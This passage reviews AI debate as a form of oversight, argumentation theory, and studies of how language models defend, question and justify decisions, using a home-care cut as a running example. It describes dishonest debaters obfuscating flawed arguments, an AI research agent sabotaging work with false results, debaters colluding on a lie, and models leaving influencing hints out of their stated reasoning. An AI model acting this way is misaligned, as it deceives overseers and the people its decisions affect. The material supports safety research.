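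Barnes and Christiano also give a method that doesn't need cryptography. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely if it is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, either the claim under discussion is true or the debater has a stock of false claims to build on. As far as they could tell, this worked for every physics question they had been studying.

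An honest argument and a dishonest one look nearly the same to the judge. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. If one of the dishonest argument's 200 steps is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 5 percent chance of finding it.

Checking whether an argument matches the debater's real reasons isn't a reliable way to catch obfuscation, because an honest expert's argument may not match either. The expert's real reason may be an intuition built on hundreds of cases, which a lay judge can't assess. The expert then has to construct a separate argument for the judge, so the stated justification isn't faithful to the expert's reasoning even though the expert is telling the truth.

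*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem with a version of debate in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected reward even when its computing power is limited. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that a person could check, which focusing on one disputed step was supposed to make unnecessary. For a large piece of software, writing out the argument would mean documenting how and why every part works.

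### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the zooming but change what Bob has to do. They circulated a first version in 2025, and the current one corrects an error in its main theorem. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. The moves are roughly these:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer to the question is yes.
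2. Alice breaks the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a human to judge.

Alice gets an initial reward if her answer matches Bob's first estimate. After that, she gains when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's errors and loses when she gets it wrong. The size of each gain or loss depends on how far off Bob was.

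Suppose Alice claims that something is true because 20 steps all hold, and the human judges whichever step she picks. The protocol's setting ρ, explained below, is 4 in this example. In the table, "bluffing" means that Bob says the claim is certainly false because exactly one step is wrong, but that he has no idea which, so he gives each step a 95 percent chance of being right.

| Alice's argument | Bob's strategy | Alice's average reward |
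| --- | --- | --- |
| One step is wrong, and neither side knows which | Says so | 0 |
| All 20 steps are right | Agrees with her | 0.0625 |
| All 20 steps are right | Bluffs | 0.05 |

In the first row, Alice can say that 95 percent is too low for some step. She gains 0.05 if the step is right and loses 0.95 if it is wrong, so her expected gain from obfuscation is zero.

The other two rows show that Bob loses less by bluffing than by admitting that Alice is right, so he has an incentive to reject a correct argument. This happens because the argument is fragile, and one wrong step out of 20 would make it fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out fragile arguments with a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε.

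If two thirds of studies show that a drug works, the claim that most studies do has a ρ of 4. This is because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. For an argument that needs all 20 of its steps, ρ is 20. With the setting at 20, Bob would do better to agree with Alice, but her reward for the correct argument would fall to 0.0025.

They prove two main results, where *d* is the number of levels in the breakdown:

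- **Completeness:** if Alice knows the answers to all the subclaims and her breakdown is stable, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, whatever Bob does. This holds for all but a small share of questions.
- **Soundness:** for any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to about the share of questions she answers correctly, multiplied by 1/ρ^(d+1). He needs only moderately more computing power than she does.

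Soundness doesn't require stability, so fragile arguments make the method less useful but not less safe. But soundness holds only on average over many questions, and the woman's case could be an exception. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Nobody could run its procedure for constructing him, because each step needs the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way. The computation Bob needs also grows so fast with the number of subclaims per round that handling 20 at once would be impractical. A real debate would have to cover 20 steps over several rounds, with a few subclaims in each.

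*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since given a simpler method for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either show that the breakdown is too fragile, in which case Alice loses, or continue the debate on a randomly chosen subclaim.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and that a majority would settle it. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of those. If she says that 50 of the 99 support it, Bob wins by pointing out that one error would overturn the majority. Honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for each question separately. With three levels and ρ at 4, a single run may catch a false claim only 1 time in 64, so the debate has to be run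 many times.

There is also a proof that no method can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that can only be queried. Fragile arguments therefore need a different approach, such as formal proof.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect legal arguments to be stable because they pool many uncertain pieces of evidence. That seems right for disputed facts, but rules often work differently. If someone must meet ten separate conditions to qualify for a benefit, the argument that she qualifies has a ρ of 10, while an argument that she doesn't qualify needs only one unmet condition.

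### When judges make the same mistake

Using several judges can average out their random errors but not an error they share. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. Suppose most judges think anyone who sounds fine on the phone is fine. They would then give D little weight, and a system trained on their verdicts would learn to rely on phone assessments.

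One possible fix is to let Bob overrule the judge on a small share of questions, say 1 percent. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice could then win only with an argument that would survive that many wrong verdicts. But it is hard to decide which set of questions the 1 percent should apply to. People may be right on 99 percent of the questions they normally encounter, but debaters choose which questions reach the judge, and could learn to choose the ones people get wrong.

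A few wrong verdicts can also lead a debater to make many more mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who must learn the right answers from a judge's verdicts. It constructs problems in which a learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to *d × k* if the judge errs *k* times. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels need add only slightly more than *k* mistakes in the long run. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that practical debate training would be this fragile.

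Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, make human error an explicit assumption. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The case has four claims:

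- Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
- An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
- Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The second claim needs "good human input", meaning that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that debates produce. Buhl and colleagues restrict the agent to questions on which they expect less systematic bias, and exclude value judgements. They say that nobody could yet make a strong safety argument from the sketch.

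Neither restriction would suit the home-care case. Deciding how much risk of a fall is tolerable requires a value judgement. A research company may be able to absorb a few wrong results, but a low average error rate does little to help a woman who has wrongly lost eight hours of care.

### Debate and argumentation theory compared

| | Debate between AI systems | Argumentation theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
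| Who looks for objections? | An opponent that is rewarded for winning | Anyone who takes part, with no particular incentive |
| When does an objection succeed? | When the judge accepts it | When it meets stated rules, such as those for undercutting |
| How do several objections combine? | One unanswered flaw can decide the debate | By a semantics, a scoring formula or a standard of proof |
| Can anyone dispute the rule linking reasons to conclusion? | Not in the main theorems | Yes, because a warrant needs backing |
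| What should a losing side do? | Keep fighting, because switching loses | Withdraw the claim |

The fourth row matters most for contested decisions. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees at the start on how the subclaims determine the answer, for instance by majority. In Toulmin's terms, they treat the warrant as settled. But the woman and the care service might agree on every fact about her and still dispute whether an "independent" score should lead to 12 hours.

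Debate researchers have had to add rules as people found ways to cheat. Some debaters made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination. The opponent can question a copy of the debater saved at the time of each statement, which doesn't know how the debate continued. They also required debaters to state explicit claims, to stop them from dodging questions. These rules resemble the pragma-dialectical requirements to use clear language and defend a standpoint on request, but in AI debate, a debater who breaks them loses.

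Weighing evidence remains difficult in debate. A debater normally wins by exposing one flaw, even if the opponent's other points are good. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't suit a case built from several weak pieces of evidence. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a weak point counts as a flaw only if the debater was too confident in it. They aren't sure human judges could handle this.

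Some researchers doubt that a contest is the right format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) borrows from mediation, in which the parties look for the crux of their disagreement and acknowledge what is valid in the other side's case. This is closer than a contest to the discussion van Eemeren and Grootendorst had in mind. Lechner and colleagues also construct problems on which opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. But Irving and colleagues point out that two systems rewarded for appearing honest together could agree on the same lie.

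### The game behind the grounded extension

The two-player version of Dung's test has stricter rules than debate. A proponent puts forward an argument, and the players then take turns attacking each other's last argument. Whoever has no legal move loses. Only the opponent can repeat an argument within a line of play. An argument belongs to the grounded extension if the proponent can win no matter what the opponent does.

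Suppose the proponent opens with A. If the opponent replies with B, the proponent answers with C, which nothing attacks, and wins. If the opponent replies with D, the proponent has no answer and loses. A is therefore outside the grounded extension, but an opponent who carelessly played B would have let the 12 hours stand. Debate is meant to prevent this by rewarding the opponent for finding D.

Unlike players of the argument game, debaters can also raise objections that the graph left out. But a debate follows only one line of argument and relies on the debaters to choose it well, while the argument game can examine every line.

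If Alice says 12 hours and Bob says 20, the winner of their debate can depend on whose reasons are examined. If the exchange turns to Alice's argument A, argument D refutes it and Bob wins. If it turns to Bob's argument B, argument C refutes it and Alice wins. Grounded semantics accepts neither A nor B.

As a partial remedy, Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends that answer. A debater who answered "the file doesn't settle this" could use D against one side and C against the other. The judge has to be strict about accepting such answers, since debate would be useless if "nobody can know" always won.

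### How the rules assign a burden

The argument game bars the proponent from repeating an argument, which works as a burden of persuasion. If A and B attack each other and there are no other arguments, a proponent who opens with A meets B, can't play A again, and loses. Opening with B fails in the same way, so a standoff counts against whoever makes the claim. The usual game for credulous preferred semantics instead lets the proponent repeat arguments and bars the opponent from doing so, so the proponent can win by opening with either A or B.

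The rules of a debate also determine which side bears the burden of proof. In the original recursive version, the burden is on the challenger, Bob, who loses if he can't identify a flaw in Alice's argument. This is why obfuscation works. Prover-estimator debate moves the burden to Alice, who is making the claim. She has to find a fault in Bob's probabilities, and Bob wins if neither side can find one.

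However, the burden of proof comes with Alice's role, so she has to prove her answer whether she argues for or against the cut. A care service that wanted the burden to fall only on the case for the cut would have to require Alice to argue for the cut, and let the woman keep her 20 hours whenever Alice failed.

The 2018 proposal has no standard of proof beyond the judge's preference for one side. It does mention komi, the 6.5 points the second player in Go receives for moving second, as a way to correct an unfair advantage. If judges gave scores, a similar handicap could require the side arguing for a cut to win by a clear margin.

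### Would an obfuscated argument pass the critical questions?

A has only two steps, so little can be hidden in it. But suppose the service defends its whole scoring formula with a 200-step argument about studies, statistical adjustments and costs, and one step is wrong. A patient reviewer could ask Walton's six questions about every step that relies on an expert, which might mean up to 1,200 questions. Nearly all would get good answers. A question about the faulty step would help only if someone could recognize the answer as bad, and in an obfuscated argument even the debaters can't, so the error would probably go unnoticed.

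Dung's framework would accept it too, because a flaw that nobody has identified isn't in the graph. The opponent could object that some step must be wrong, but if that counted as an attack, it would defeat every long argument, including sound ones.

The cogency test does a little better, because it requires the premises to be sufficient as a whole. If each of 200 steps is 99 percent likely to be right, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 13 percent. A reader who did this calculation would reject the argument, but would also reject a sound argument of the same length. The stability condition likewise excludes sound arguments along with flawed ones.

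A rebutting argument is more promising because it doesn't need to locate the error. A quick primality test shows that RSA-2048 has factors without finding one. Similarly, if many people the formula scored as "independent" later fell at home, this would count against the formula even if nobody could find the faulty step.

It would also help to ask whether someone would have noticed if a step were wrong, which separates Hahn and Oaksford's tested drug from their ghosts. Barnes and Christiano suggest that an honest debater could make this point in the RSA case, because errors in the proof of the quick test should be much easier to spot than factors of RSA-2048. But in the physics debates, they couldn't find a way for the judge to tell the two kinds of argument apart.

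## Tests of AI systems against argumentation standards

Argumentation theorists developed their standards for people, and researchers have begun applying them to language models. Henselmans and colleagues gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas, challenged their answers with Walton's critical questions, and scored the replies using Govier's cogency criteria. They scored how well each model defended its answer, so they didn't need to know which answers were right.

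### Nine models under questioning

The dilemmas came from MoralChoice, a collection of short moral scenarios. The researchers used only its ambiguous ones, and left out the two actions that the collection suggests for each, so that the models had to answer in their own words. The test had four phases:

1. The model answers a dilemma. The researchers separate the reasoning it writes before answering from the justification it gives with the answer, and put each through the remaining phases.
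2. A judge, the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, picks the argumentation scheme that best fits the text from a list of 13, with about 45 more in reserve. It then rewords the scheme's critical questions to refer to the people and actions in the dilemma.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, separately score each answer for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, and then score the whole defence on the same three criteria. Each criterion can be unmet (0), partly met (0.5) or fully met (1).

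Suppose a model had to defend argument A, the case for cutting the woman's care to 12 hours. The argument's two steps need different schemes, expert opinion and established rule. Both are on the list of 13, but the judge picks only one scheme for each text. If it picked established rule, it might never check whether the assessor saw the woman get out of a chair, and A could score well without any mention of the phone call.

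Two judges scored each of the 3,389 defences, producing 6,778 sets of scores. A defence failed if it left any criterion unmet on even one question, and 18.2 percent failed. The judges agreed 89.6 percent of the time on whether a defence had failed, and a human reviewer settled the other cases.

| Model | Average score | Defences that failed | Same scheme in reasoning and justification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
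| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | Not known |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Large | 0.74 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 58.0% |

Claude and Llama account for about two thirds of the failures. Claude's average still equals DeepSeek's because the judges rated Claude's claims much more acceptable (about 0.95 against 0.78), which offset its low sufficiency scores.

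Most failures concerned sufficiency. Relevance failures stayed under 0.5 percent for every model, so the models nearly always addressed what the judge had asked. These high relevance scores raise the overall averages, which are all well above 0.5 and lead Henselmans and colleagues to conclude that models can defend their reasoning comfortably. Six of the nine models scored between 0.48 and 0.57 on whether the defence as a whole had dealt adequately with the questions. GPT-5.4 did best with 0.61, while Claude and Llama were well below 0.5. A typical defence was therefore relevant and believable but only partly sufficient.

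### What the scores measure

The weak defences were about as long as the strong ones but contained more hedging. Words such as "might" and "perhaps" appeared about 13 times per thousand words in defences whose individual answers scored low for sufficiency, compared with 9 times in the other defences. Only 2.1 percent of the scored defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. Models usually responded to a question about a claim by qualifying the claim without withdrawing it.

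It's hard to know whether to count a concession against a system. Suppose someone asks whether the assessor saw the woman stand up, and the system replies that 12 hours may be too few if the assessment was only a phone call. This is the right reply, but it weakens the case for 12 hours, so a judge who applies the criteria correctly should score the argument low for sufficiency. A system that bluffed might score higher. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one. They want tests in which the people affected take part and can accept or reject what the system concedes. Until such tests exist, a developer could probably raise a model's score by training it to hedge less, which would make it a worse source of advice.

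Another concern is that both judges, Claude and GPT-5.4, were also among the models tested, and Claude chose the schemes and worded the questions. But favouritism doesn't seem to explain the failure rates. Claude did badly, and GPT-5.4 found Claude's defences insufficient about as often as Claude did. The two judges also agreed on 99.5 percent of GPT-5.4's defences, nearly all of which passed.

The 89.6 percent agreement is less impressive than it sounds because most defences pass. Two judges who each failed 18.2 percent of them at random would agree about 70 percent of the time. For Claude's and Llama's defences, where failures were common, the judges agreed only about 70 percent of the time, and random judges with the same failure rates would have agreed about half the time. The human reviewer looked only at disagreements, so nobody checked whether the judges were right when they agreed.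 Some of Llama's failures were also technical, because it often didn't follow the format that separated its reasoning from its answer, and the judges scored the jumbled text.

The models could consult only the scenario, so their answers couldn't bring in new facts. On the Bayesian account, those answers should therefore hardly raise anyone's confidence in a verdict. A high score shows that a model can argue for its verdict, but the study didn't test whether it could have argued equally well for the opposite one. A good defence also doesn't guarantee a consistent position. Henselmans and colleagues report that the same models fail separate tests of whether their moral verdicts are coherent.

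### Private reasoning and public justification

In all eight models whose private reasoning Henselmans and colleagues could score, the defence of that reasoning against questions scored higher on average than the defence of the justification then written for readers. The researchers suggest that models list trade-offs and possible failures while deciding, but leave many of them out of the justification.

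The differences were only two or three hundredths of a point on most criteria, and the researchers couldn't exclude a simpler explanation for them. A model defending its reasoning could see both the reasoning and the justification, whereas a model defending its justification could see only the justification. In most models the reasoning was also between one and a half and five times as long, which gave the judges more material to assess. Length probably doesn't fully explain the differences, because Claude's reasoning was shorter than its justification and still did better.

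However, Claude's and Gemini's texts were only summaries of their reasoning, generated by Anthropic and Google, and such summaries can misdescribe the reasoning they replace. GPT-5.4 returned its reasoning encrypted, so the researchers had to leave it out of the comparison. A care service using such a model could give the woman only the justification, which may be the weaker of the two texts.

The justification also often used a different type of argument from the reasoning. The judge matched the two texts to different schemes in at least a fifth of the dilemmas for each model, and in 42 percent for Llama. Both texts mostly used what Walton calls value-based practical reasoning, which recommends an action because it serves a goal that some value supports. This scheme fell from about 72 percent of the reasoning texts to 67 percent of the justifications, while arguments from consequences rose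 from about 8 to 16 percent. Henselmans and colleagues think that consequences are easier to defend in a short text.

One model did all the classifying, so some of the changes may just be inconsistent labels, especially in texts that mix several arguments. But random inconsistency wouldn't explain why arguments from consequences doubled. If the change is real, it causes a problem for anyone who relies on critical questions. Suppose a care system decided on 12 hours because it gave more weight to fairness between clients than to the woman's safety, and then wrote that the cut was unlikely to lead to a fall. The questions for an argument from consequences would lead her to dispute the risk of falling. She wouldn't learn that she needed to argue about fairness. (Whether reasoning text itself reports what produced a decision is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

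### Can models ask useful critical questions?

In that study, the questions came from Walton's lists. A woman who receives a letter about her care hours is unlikely to know those lists, but she could ask a language model what to question. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) introduced this as a task for language models. It reported that the lists don't contain every valid question, which agrees with Godden and Walton's view that no list is complete. The models of the time struggled to produce valid questions. They tended to ask about evidence, consequences and definitions, while the schemes led to other kinds of questions.

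*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) presents a larger test built from 220 passages of real argument, including US election debates, a BBC radio programme on moral issues, and online comments about airline rules. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled nearly 5,000 questions about these passages. A question was "useful" if its answer could challenge an argument in the text, "unhelpful" if it was valid but unlikely to do so, and "invalid" if, for instance, it was unrelated to the text or could apply to any text. When two annotators labelled the same questions, their agreement was moderate (0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

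Eleven models then wrote three questions for each of 34 passages. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 57 percent useful questions, and the worst, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 42 percent. These figures are probably a little low, because the scoring program counted a new question as not useful if it found no labelled question that asked for the same information.

Some models often reused the same wording. Half of the questions from the two Qwen models followed one of two templates, and Claude often asked what evidence supported some claim in the passage. Formulaic questions can still be useful. "What evidence supports the claim that she is independent?" would lead directly to the ten-minute phone call. Claude did well because it was better at choosing which claim to ask about.

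Researchers also competed on the same task in 2025, and the best system scored 67.6 percent (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task*). Three of the four leading teams gave their models information about argumentation schemes. The winning team used one language model to write eight candidate questions, four with the passage's schemes in the prompt and four without, and a second model to choose the best three (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025, *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*).

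In their preliminary tests, 62 percent of the questions from the mixture of prompts were useful, compared with 58 percent without schemes and 57 percent with schemes only. When they gave the model one scheme at a time, the figure fell to 52 percent. Walton's lists therefore seem to help a model most when it does not have to follow them.

The test of the second model is more informative. The table shows how many of the three questions chosen from the eight were useful, depending on who chose them.

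| How the three questions were chosen | Useful questions |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 55.9% |
| By a language model | 59.3% |
| By a program that knew the labels | 93.5% |

The candidates nearly always included enough good questions, but the model was barely better than chance at recognizing them. Govier's problem of choosing which objections to answer therefore arises for models too. A system might well generate a question about the phone call and then leave it out of the three it showed the woman. Both models were small, but when the team replaced them with the larger GPT-4o for its winning entry, about a third of the questions were still not useful.

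These models all date from 2025 or earlier. Current ones would probably do better, perhaps much better, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well a system could help the woman today. The gap between models' ability to write good questions and their ability to recognize them may last longer, because people also find it hard to agree on which questions are useful. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked models to label questions directly as useful, unhelpful or invalid, the labels agreed with the human ones hardly more than they would by chance.

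### Do models notice a bad justification for a correct answer?

An operator might use a language model to check justifications before sending them out. Bad justifications for correct answers are the hardest to check, because a model that can answer correctly may approve any reasoning that leads to that answer. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this with ten models. They prompted each model to answer a question correctly but give a wrong explanation, without hinting that it was wrong. They then showed the model its own text and asked whether the answer was correct but the reasoning incorrect or misleading. In other tests, they varied what was wrong with the text.

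| What the model had to write | How often it later confirmed this | Agreement corrected for chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer, correct reasons | 83% | 0.66 |
| Correct answer, wrong reasons | 79% | 0.58 |
| Wrong answer, wrong reasons | 90% | 0.79 |
| Correct answer, incomplete reasons | 46% | −0.08 |

The models usually noticed false reasons, though they varied a lot. GPT-4o confirmed its own wrong reasons every time, while GPT-5 did no better than chance. With incomplete reasons, the models as a group did no better than chance. Govier would call such reasons insufficient, and the prompt defined them much as she does, as reasoning from which an expert couldn't be sure of the answer.

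A low figure here could mean that a model wrote incomplete reasons and failed to notice, or that it wrote adequate reasons by mistake and judged them correctly. Nobody checked which had happened. The example in Mancoridis and Hitzig's own prompt shows how easily the second can occur. It asks which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and offers as an incomplete explanation that 11 is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. That explanation is enough to pick the answer, because it rules out the other three numbers. It even comes close to a proof, since every number between 2 and 24 that isn't prime is divisible by 2 or 3.

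The slip illustrates a difficulty with sufficiency, which depends on the reader, as Vorobej's definition of cogency implies. A model that checks the woman's letter may find "she scored independent" sufficient because it assumes the score came from a proper assessment.

Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the models on 215 medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. Models that agreed more often with their own earlier output across the whole set of tests also repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for their performance on medical exam questions. The pattern appeared only in comparisons between a small number of models, so it could have many causes. Still, it suggests that an operator shouldn't choose a model as a checker just because it rarely disagrees with itself.

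These results also matter for the moral dilemmas, where model judges decided which defences were sufficient, because models seem least dependable at judging sufficiency. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the predecessor of one of those judges, wrote deliberately incomplete reasons and then judged them incomplete only 23 percent of the time. The newer model also had a scoring guide and wasn't judging texts it had made incomplete on purpose, so it may have done much better. But human judges still need to confirm the finding that half of Claude's defences were insufficient.

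### Decisions computed from an argument graph

A different approach is to make the arguments produce the decision. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built a system that decides whether a claim is true in three steps:

1. A language model writes arguments for and against the claim, and sometimes further arguments for and against those.
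2. A language model gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1.
3. DF-QuAD, the scoring formula described earlier, computes the claim's final strength. If this is above 0.5, the system answers "true".

Their example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model answered "false" both when asked directly and when it reasoned step by step first. The argument system answered "true", with a strength of 0.75. Its supporting argument, that Kepler's works were once controversial, scored 0.85. The opposing argument scored 0.70 and consisted of little more than the point that precise historical records weren't available.

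Most of the claim's final score of 0.75 came from its starting score, for which the graph contains no reasons. Support exceeds attack by 0.15, so a claim that started at 0.5 would have ended at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. To end at 0.75, the claim must have started at about 0.71, so the two arguments together raised it by only about 0.04.

Freedman and colleagues tested four versions of the system on questions about common misconceptions, questions that take several steps to answer, and medical exam questions, all reworded as claims to verify. They report that it performed about as well as step-by-step reasoning and two ways of asking a model directly. So the graph didn't make the system much more accurate. Its advantage is that the justification is faithful to the final computation, because it shows the arguments and scores that DF-QuAD used. A user who thinks that missing records are no reason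 to doubt the claim can lower that argument's score and see the result change.

That kind of correction affects only one case. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* presents ArgEval, which is meant to make corrections carry over to later cases. A language model reads policy documents and builds one general graph for each option, with a condition attached to each argument, such as "applies if the patient is over 70". For each case, a language model extracts the relevant facts, a program removes the arguments whose conditions aren't met, and DF-QuAD scores the remaining arguments.

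The researchers tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They took nine treatments from four clinical guidelines and wrote descriptions of 360 invented patients, who differed in age, general condition, tumour location, one genetic marker and sex. An algorithm designed with an oncologist's help labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended. The table shows how often the scores matched these labels. The researchers tested eight versions of ArgEval, and the middle column shows results for the best version of Freedman and colleagues' method, adapted to choose among treatments.

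| Language model | Asked directly | Argument graph for each patient | ArgEval, best version | ArgEval, worst version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87.8% | 86.8% | 84.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 86.3% | 86.2% | 88.2% | 62.8% |

The best version of ArgEval performed about as well as asking the language model directly, slightly better with one model and slightly worse with the other. It also needed much less computation, since the model doesn't have to generate new arguments for each patient. But the best version was identified from results on the same 360 patients, and a hospital choosing a version in advance might have picked a much worse one.

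The matching rule was also generous. Scores from 0.5 to 1 matched "recommended", scores from 0 to 0.5 matched "not recommended", and scores from 0.25 to 0.75 matched "maybe recommended", so a score of exactly 0.5 seems to match all three labels. In half of the versions, every treatment starts at 0.5 and stays there if no argument applies to the patient. This may partly explain why those versions did better than the others. The researchers give a simpler explanation, which is that the language model set the starting scores in the other versions and could give a high score to a treatment that suits most patients but not the one in question.

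Some versions used an argumentation scheme that the researchers wrote with an expert. Its three critical questions cover reasons not to use a treatment, evidence of its benefit, and better alternatives. The scheme didn't reliably help. With gpt-oss-20b, it raised the match rate from 69 to 80 percent in one setting and lowered it from 85 to 70 percent in another.

### What a correction can and can't reach

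To show that corrections last, the ArgEval researchers took one patient for whom the system had ranked surgery and a long course of radiotherapy above a more suitable drug. They slightly lowered the scores of the arguments for the long course and raised those against it. They also reworded two definitions so that the language model would treat a tumour in the same part of the brain as this patient's as ruling out surgery. After these changes, the match rate for all 360 patients rose from 80.1 to 87.8 percent.

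This comes closer to what Leofante and colleagues mean by redress than anything else described here. If the woman showed that a phone assessment can't establish whether someone can manage a transfer, the care service could change the general graph, and every other client with a phone score would benefit. However, the invented patients differed in only four features that mattered, so one repair was bound to help many of them. The researchers also knew which treatments were right. A mistaken correction would affect just as many people, and a service could use the same controls to lower everyone's hours at once. Somebody would have to decide who may change the graph and what evidence they need.

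Faithfulness is also limited to the formula's calculation, because a language model still writes the arguments and chooses the scores. If the model scored A highly because people in the woman's district usually get 12 hours, the graph would show the calculation accurately but not the district's influence. She could dispute the score, but she would have no way of knowing that it was based on her address.

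Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, propose linking each argument to the passage it came from. This would help someone catch an invented fact, but not a biased score. They describe existing systems as prototypes that work in constrained settings, and list what nobody has yet measured, including whether people can find the mistakes in a graph and whether inspecting and correcting it takes longer than making the decision without one. In ArgEval's case study, the researchers made the corrections themselves, and they leave tests with users to future work.

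In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which a system lists several options with the evidence for and against each, instead of recommending one, and a person decides. The care manager would see the cases for 12, 16 and 20 hours side by side. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) argue that weighted argument graphs should produce the list and rank the options. They cite studies in which people who received a recommendation with an explanation either relied on it too much or dismissed it without enough thought.

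Their position paper reports no experiments. It sets out seven principles for such rankings, including that new evidence for an option should never lower its rank and that small changes in the evidence shouldn't reorder the whole list. They say it is unclear whether existing scoring methods satisfy the second. A ranking is still a kind of recommendation. If the system listed 12 hours first, with 20 hours a few hundredths of a point behind, a busy care manager might take the top option.

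## Tests of whether stated reasons are the real ones

An AI system could defend argument A well under questioning even if the care guideline had no effect on its choice of 12 hours. To find out whether stated reasons are the real ones, researchers mostly use a simple experiment:

1. Ask a model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with an added influence, such as a hint that a particular answer is right.
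3. If the answer changes to match the hint, check whether the model's stated reasons mention it.

One changed answer is weak evidence that the hint had an effect, because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. But if answers shift towards the one the hint suggests across many questions, the hint must be having an effect, and stated reasons that never mention it are incomplete.

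Most of these experiments check the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The woman would probably see only the letter that follows. The letter can leave out more than the reasoning does and, as Henselmans and colleagues found, may use a different type of argument.

### Hints that models don't mention

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test for modern language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added text to the prompt that suggested a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the added text significantly shifted the models' answers, but their step-by-step reasoning didn't mention it.

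*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar test on reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers put hints in the questions and looked at the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in only a quarter of these cases, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). The Japanese version of that page, 科学なるほど新聞's *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026), gives a rate of 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. It also reports that Claude's reasoning was about 1.4 times as long when it didn't disclose the hint, so brevity can't explain the omission. The longer texts often went through the options one by one, as if that had produced the answer.

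Disclosure rates depend heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that disclosure also depends on where a cue is placed and how it is delivered. A single overall percentage is therefore a poor guide to whether a care system would disclose its use of a postcode. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found systematic biases that models didn't mention even when the prompts were ordinary and contained no planted hints.

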